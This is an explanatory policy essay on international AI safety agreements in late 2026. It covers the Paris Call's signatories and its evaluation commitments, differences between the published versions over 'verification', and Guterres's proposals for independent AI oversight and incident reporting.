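The quickest agreement so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

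The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, and build a public repository. These measures would be useful to a ministry without evaluators if someone other than the developer decided what was sensitive. The signatories also endorsed independent evaluation in general terms. But developers promised to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets evaluators in only when it chooses could say that it already complies.

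The published versions also differ by one important word, "verification". In Canada's text, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification to that list. No version of the declaration creates inspectors. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

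At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. He also wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, which could give poorer countries computers to run their own tests. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

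In a year, governments could agree on a common form for reporting incidents, each name a contact point, and choose some shared tests. They could also start comparing cloud companies' records with developers' declarations where national law allows it. Putting meters into the world's chips would take far longer, and negotiating inspections in San Francisco or Hangzhou probably would too. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so the work will fall to a successor whom UN members have yet to choose. The United States and China, which did not sign the September call or the Paris one, can each veto the choice.
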